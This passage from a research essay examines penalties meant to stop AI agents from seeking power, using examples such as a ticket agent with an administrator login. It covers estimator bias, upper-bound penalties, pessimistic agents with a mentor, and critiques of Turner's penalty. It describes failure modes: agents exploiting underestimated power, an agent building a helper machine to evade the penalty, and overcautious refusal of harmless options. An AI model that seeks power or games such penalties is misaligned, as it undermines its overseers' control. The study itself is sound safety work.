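In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the environment reports every cost exactly, so 1,000 episodes give a good approximation of the truth. The researchers acknowledge that costs may be noisy in practice. There is no such report for power, and a thousand sessions with an administrator login show only what agents did with it. If the agents only repaired accounts, the logs contain little evidence that the login also opens every mailbox.

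The direction of the bias may also differ. A cost critic's estimates are too low because it learns from minimized estimates, whereas attainable utility is a maximum, which learned estimates tend to overstate. But an agent that plans ahead must also estimate the total of its future power penalties. Because it tries to keep that total low, as a constrained agent does with its costs, it could underestimate the total in the same way. This could happen even if the power figure at each step were exact, and it would add to any error in the power estimator.

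### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to plot an estimator's error against true power in an agent trained with a penalty on that estimate. Several studies did part of this. Song and colleagues compared estimates with exact values in small environments but trained no agent against them. Gao and colleagues plotted a critic's error against training time, but for cost instead of power. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents with a penalty for power at each step. Power is defined as how much one agent could reduce another's return by acting against it. The training program computes this by resetting a simulator and replaying the step with a hostile action, so only the value of what follows has to be learned.

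Exact power is also hard to compute in larger environments. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) trained an empowerment estimator on existing data, froze it and used it to guide exploration. True empowerment was intractable to compute in the paper's continuous environments, so the researchers could check only whether the estimates looked sensible, for example whether they were higher near the centre of a maze than in its dead ends.

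A small gridworld would avoid this problem. The agent could be in a closed 3-by-3 room with a locked door in the middle of one wall and a large hall beyond it. From beside the door, it could reach 9 cells within five moves without the key (3.2 bits of empowerment) and 34 cells with it (5.1 bits). To compute empowerment for every cell of a 100-cell map, with and without the key, a program would follow 3,125 action sequences from each of 200 states. That is 625,000 sequences in all, which a computer can easily handle.

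The experiment would separately vary the link between reward and power and the coverage of the power estimator's training logs. The task's reward would be either in the hall, where the agent needs the key to reach it, or in the starting room. The logs would include 0, 10, or 1,000 sessions in which an agent holds the key. The experimenters would train a penalized agent for each combination, with the estimator frozen in some runs and still learning in others. An agent penalized on exact empowerment would serve as a control. If it also takes the key, the fault lies in the penalty weight, not the estimates.

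For each run, the plot would show every state's true power on one axis and its estimated power minus its true power on the other. Larger points would mark states the penalized agent visits more often. If the worry is right, the estimates fall further below true power as true power rises, and the states the agent visits most are among the most underestimated. This pattern should be stronger when the reward is in the hall. If it is equally strong when the reward is in the starting room, the errors alone are drawing the agent to the key, as they sometimes do in Model A. The experimenters could also use the data to calculate the slope of the estimates against true power and the correlation between value and power, and check whether the penalty reverses where Model B predicts.

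Researchers could run a rougher version of this test with language in the MACHIAVELLI games, whose annotations give a power figure for every action. They could compare the classifier's miss rate on all powerful actions with its miss rate on the powerful actions the penalized agent chooses, grouping actions by how much power they give.

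## Using the link between reward and power to correct the penalty

The link between reward and power makes errors more dangerous, but designers can also use it. If well-rewarded options usually bring more power, an option's high task value is a reason to suspect that it is powerful, even when the estimator has no data about that option.

### Filling gaps with expected power

The simplest correction replaces each missing estimate with the average power of options that have the same task value. In Model B, where value $V$ and power $P$ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, that average is $\rho V$. The score of an unfamiliar option becomes

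$$V-\lambda\rho V=(1-\lambda\rho)V.$$

At ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, the corrected score of an unfamiliar option is $0.4V$. The correction helps when the agent also has familiar options. Suppose it has 1,000 familiar options with exact power estimates and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the uncorrected estimator assigns average power to every unfamiliar option. The best familiar option scores about 2.90 and the best unfamiliar one about 3.24, so the agent picks an unfamiliar option about 77% of the time. After the correction, the best unfamiliar option scores 1.30, and the agent almost always picks a familiar one.

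The correction doesn't change how the unfamiliar options rank against each other, because it multiplies all their scores by 0.4. If all the options are unfamiliar, the agent still takes the most valuable of the 1,000, whose expected power is $0.6\times3.24=1.94$, the same as with no penalty. Raising λ doesn't change this choice until λ = 1.67, where every score is zero. Above that, the agent prefers the least valuable option.

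Whether more valuable options score better or worse depends on how much power comes with each extra unit of reward, multiplied by λ. In Model A, power rises by 4 when value rises by 2, so the product is 2 and more valuable options score worse. Filling in the average power for a given value works perfectly in this model, because a value of 3 always means a power of 5.

Designers would have to learn that rate from options whose power they know. For the ticket agent, these are logging off, passing tickets on and working by the ordinary route. A straight line fitted to the three options rises by 0.29 bits per extra ticket. It predicts 4.8 bits for the login, which resolves 16 tickets an hour and actually gives 8 bits. If this prediction replaces the missing estimate, the login scores $16-9.5=6.5$ against 4 for the ordinary route, so the agent uses the login. A line fitted to all five of the agent's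 options would predict 8.9 bits, enough to stop the agent from doing so, but fitting that line requires knowing the login's power in advance.

The designers can correct the estimator's output instead of discarding it. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moves noisy estimates further. Suppose the designers in Model A expect options worth 3 to have a power of 5, give or take 1, and know that the estimates for these options are typically off by 2. The best weighted average gives the estimate a weight of 1/5 and the expected power a weight of 4/5. An estimate of 2, which would have made the agent choose the option, becomes 4.4, and the option scores 3 − 4.4 = −1.4.

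The same remedy backfires if the designers overlook the link between reward and power. If they expect a power of 1 from every option, give or take 1, blending that expectation with a correct estimate of 5 gives 1.8, and the agent takes a powerful option almost every time. Arbital notes more generally that the remedy assumes the expectations and noise figures are correct, and that a search over many options will find where either is wrong.

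Even a correct average may be the wrong thing to penalize. In Model B, an option with a value of 3.24 has an average power of 1.94, but its actual power has a standard deviation of 0.8 and exceeds 3 about 9% of the time. These cases average out over many choices if the agent can give power back, but otherwise one of them may be permanent. Averaging bits also understates harm that grows with the number of things an agent can do. For the login that may have expired, the average estimate of 5.5 bits corresponds to 45 distinguishable outcomes, while the average number of outcomes is 132.

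### Penalizing an upper bound on power

To guard against bad cases, designers can penalize a high estimate of power, such as the average estimate plus a multiple of its typical error. In Model A the typical error is 0.1 for the 100 ordinary options and 2 for the ten powerful ones. The table shows what the agent does as this multiple increases. In the last column, the ten powerful options are replaced with a single unfamiliar option that is valuable and harmless, with a value of 3 and a power of 1.

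| Error spreads added | Chance that the agent picks a powerful option | Chance that the agent picks the harmless option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 81% |
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 2 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 2% |

Two error spreads nearly eliminate the dangerous choice, but the agent then refuses the harmless option 85% of the time, even though that option's correct score is 2, compared with 0 for an ordinary one.

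The link doubles the allowance that designers need for this caution. If powerful options were worth only 1, like the ordinary ones, an allowance of one error spread would reduce the chance of choosing one to 1%. The link also increases the reward the agent loses by refusing unfamiliar options, because those are often the most valuable ones it has. If they were worth no more than ordinary options, the agent could avoid them all without losing any reward.

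The method also needs a reliable estimate of the error. Engineers often train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but this can understate the error, because networks that drift toward the same average answer will agree on the inputs least like their training data. If the designers in Model A estimate the error on the powerful options at 0.5 instead of 2, adding two spreads leaves a 48% chance of a dangerous choice. If they estimate the error correctly for nine of the ten powerful options but put it at zero for the last, the chance is still 16%.

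Without an estimate of an option's power, designers could still use the link between reward and power to set an upper bound on it. In Model B, power given value has an average of $0.6V$ and a standard deviation of 0.8, so a bound two standard deviations above the average is $0.6V+1.6$, and at λ = 1 the score is $0.4V-1.6$. An agent that can also do nothing, for a score of 0, will act only if it finds an option with a value above 4, which happens about 3% of the time among 1,000 unfamiliar options. Because the bound blocks moderately powerful options and lets through only those that look most rewarding, an option that gets through has an expected power of about 2.5, compared with an average of 1.94 when there is no penalty.

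According to Arbital, an agent cautious enough never to underestimate its uncertainty might never act, or its programmers might find the caution such a hindrance that they switch it off in cases that seem safe. A company tired of an agent that refuses harmless new forms might exempt all web forms from the upper bound, which would also exempt an administrator's password-reset page.

### A pessimistic agent with a guarantee

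An upper bound on power is a worst-case assumption about one number. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to everything its agent predicts. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and it updates its belief in each model as evidence arrives. At every step, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then picks the policy for which that value is highest.

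Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs. If the modeled mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

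Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent switching off the audit log. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model μ. The proof uses a twin of μ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward from then on, and $c_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the twin divided by its initial belief in μ. Until $E$ happens, every observation fits both models equally well, so this ratio doesn't change. If β is high enough that the agent always considers the twin, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

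The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period with the mentor in charge would increase the agent's belief in μ, which would lower the required β. It would not raise $c_E$, since ordinary experience doesn't favour either twin.

The bound has no reward term. The login's worst-case value is zero however many tickets it would resolve, so the link between reward and power does not affect the guarantee. The link does affect how often the agent asks for help, because the agent defers more often when the mentor might earn much more reward. If the ticket agent thinks its human supervisor might use the login, it is likely to pass the decision to the supervisor, which is reasonable if the supervisor can be trusted with it.

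The guarantee for an event ends once that event has happened. After the supervisor has used an administrator login once, "using an administrator login" is no longer unprecedented, although the result still covers narrower events such as using the login to read mailboxes. The result also covers harmless new events, such as using the company's new form, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would wait for the mentor to use the form first.

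Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the twin, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum. The result rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor does not cause it either. The largest drawback is the computation required, since they give no practical algorithm except for very simple collections of models. Simple pessimism also does not work reliably in practice. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments Gaskett published in 2003, in which always planning for the worst did more harm than good.

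Cohen and Hutter do prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, heads earns 1 and tails 1/2, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. They also expect a pessimistic agent to do much better than a human mentor on complicated tasks, based on the informal argument that people often miss patterns that are 99% certain to be real.

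### Penalizing the agent's ability to do its own task

A power estimator trained on logs has little data where the reward leads the agent. Turner's 2020 proposal to measure power by the agent's ability to do its own task changes this, because the agent has to learn the value of states for its task anyway, and it collects most of its data where the reward leads. His final version gives the agent

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max(V_a-V_\varnothing,\,0)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

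$V_a$ is the expected optimal value, for the task reward $R$, of the state that follows the action, and $V_\varnothing$ is the same quantity for doing nothing. The numerator therefore leaves out the immediate reward and penalizes only gains in future ability. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step, and it keeps the penalty from vanishing when the agent could gain the same power a step later.

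Errors in this measure partly cancel. If the agent's value network underestimates what the login is worth for the task, the penalty is too small, but so is the agent's incentive to use the login. Errors in an estimator that is separate from the task don't cancel this way. The agent still has to rely on a guess, which may be wrong, the first time it encounters a login.

In the off-switch gridworld, Turner's original penalty failed at every weight up to 1, while the new version failed only at weights up to 0.125. This is encouraging, but the test involves a single power-seeking action in a tiny environment.

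Critics soon objected that the penalty measures how well the agent is doing its task, not how much power it has. A short calculation supports them. When rewards depend only on the state, the immediate reward is the same whether the agent acts or waits. For the best available action, the denominator is then γ times the numerator, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ whatever the action does. Taking over the company's network would therefore receive the same penalty as a small improvement to the agent's work, if each were the best action available at the time.

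Suppose the agent earns 10 tickets an hour if it changes nothing. The login would raise this to 16, and the new form would raise it to 12. Each improvement stays available if the agent waits, and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. Considered separately, the login is worth 54 discounted tickets and the form 18, but each incurs the same one-time penalty of $1.11\lambda$. For any λ between about 16 and 49, the agent takes the login and refuses the harmless form.

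Dropping the denominator makes the penalty proportional to the gain. In this example the penalty becomes $6\lambda$ for the login and $2\lambda$ for the form. Both are worth taking if λ is below 9 and neither is if λ is above 9, so no value of λ allows one and rules out the other. This is the extreme case of the problem with filling in expected power in Model B, because measured power is now the same as task value. The critics predicted this when they said that the agent would either pursue its task as usual or do nothing useful, depending on λ. One of them asked for a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing, and the penalty has to make it choose the first.

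The measure also fails to detect harm that doesn't help with the task. One critic imagined an AI system that earns its reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks, since reading them would make it better at its job, but would not discourage it from letting a virus escape.

Another objection is that the agent could avoid the penalty by building a machine to pursue the task on its behalf. Suppose it programs the machine to hold the agent back for one step if the machine is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a step late. Continuing to build and pausing for a step then have the same value for the task, so the agent incurs no penalty for continuing. Once the machine is running, the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, while the machine can gain any amount of power. Accurate estimates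 would not prevent this, because the penalty is defined by what the agent itself can do. Turner accepted that his critics had good arguments against his equations as they stood, but still thought a better version of the idea might exist.

### Refitting, milder optimization and other tasks

If the power estimator is refitted on the states the agent visits, the link between reward and power helps to correct it, because the agent tries the most rewarding options first and the estimator learns their true power. But the link also leads the agent to try high-power options before it settles on one. Suppose that in Model B all 1,000 options start with an estimate of average power, and that one visit reveals an option's true power. With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, the agent tries about a dozen options before it settles, and their average power is about 1.5. Without the link, it tries one or two options, which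 have average power. Refitting can correct only the estimates, as Arbital notes of learning in general, so it can't fix a flaw in the definition of power, such as the one the helper exploits. Refitting also shrinks the uncertainty that an upper-bound penalty relies on, so an agent with a flawed measure may become less cautious as it learns.

Limiting how hard the agent optimizes weakens the effect of the link without changing the link itself. If an agent in Model B with no usable power estimates picks at random from the most valuable tenth of 1,000 options instead of taking the best, its expected power falls from 1.94 to 1.05 and its task value falls in proportion, from 3.24 to 1.75. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the power-seeking theorems to agents that are far from optimal. In the fork with one end state on the left and three on the right, an agent that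 picks at random among all the end states it finds good enough still goes right three times out of four. A quantilizer offers firmer protection by picking at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions that a trusted source such as the logged agents would take. It can't take any action more than ten times as often as they did, whatever the estimator's errors and however large the reward. The limit is looser for plans with many steps, because eight such choices in a row could make a path up to $10^8$ times as likely. A commenter on a post in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer at all an open problem.

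Designers can weaken the link by choosing tasks that need no extra power. Suppose the company rewards the ticket agent only for the first 10 tickets each hour. With correct estimates, the login then scores $10-16=-6$. The agent uses it only if the estimator estimates the login's power at below 3 bits, which would mean rating an administrator account below an ordinary one. The estimator would have to be wrong by more than 5 bits instead of 2. In Model B without the link, even an estimate of 30% of true power keeps the agent away from power. The capped reward also removes the agent's reason to use the new form, but the company loses the two extra tickets an hour. Some jobs, such as repairing accounts for a whole company, always require administrator access, and designers of those tasks still need an accurate estimate of what that access allows.
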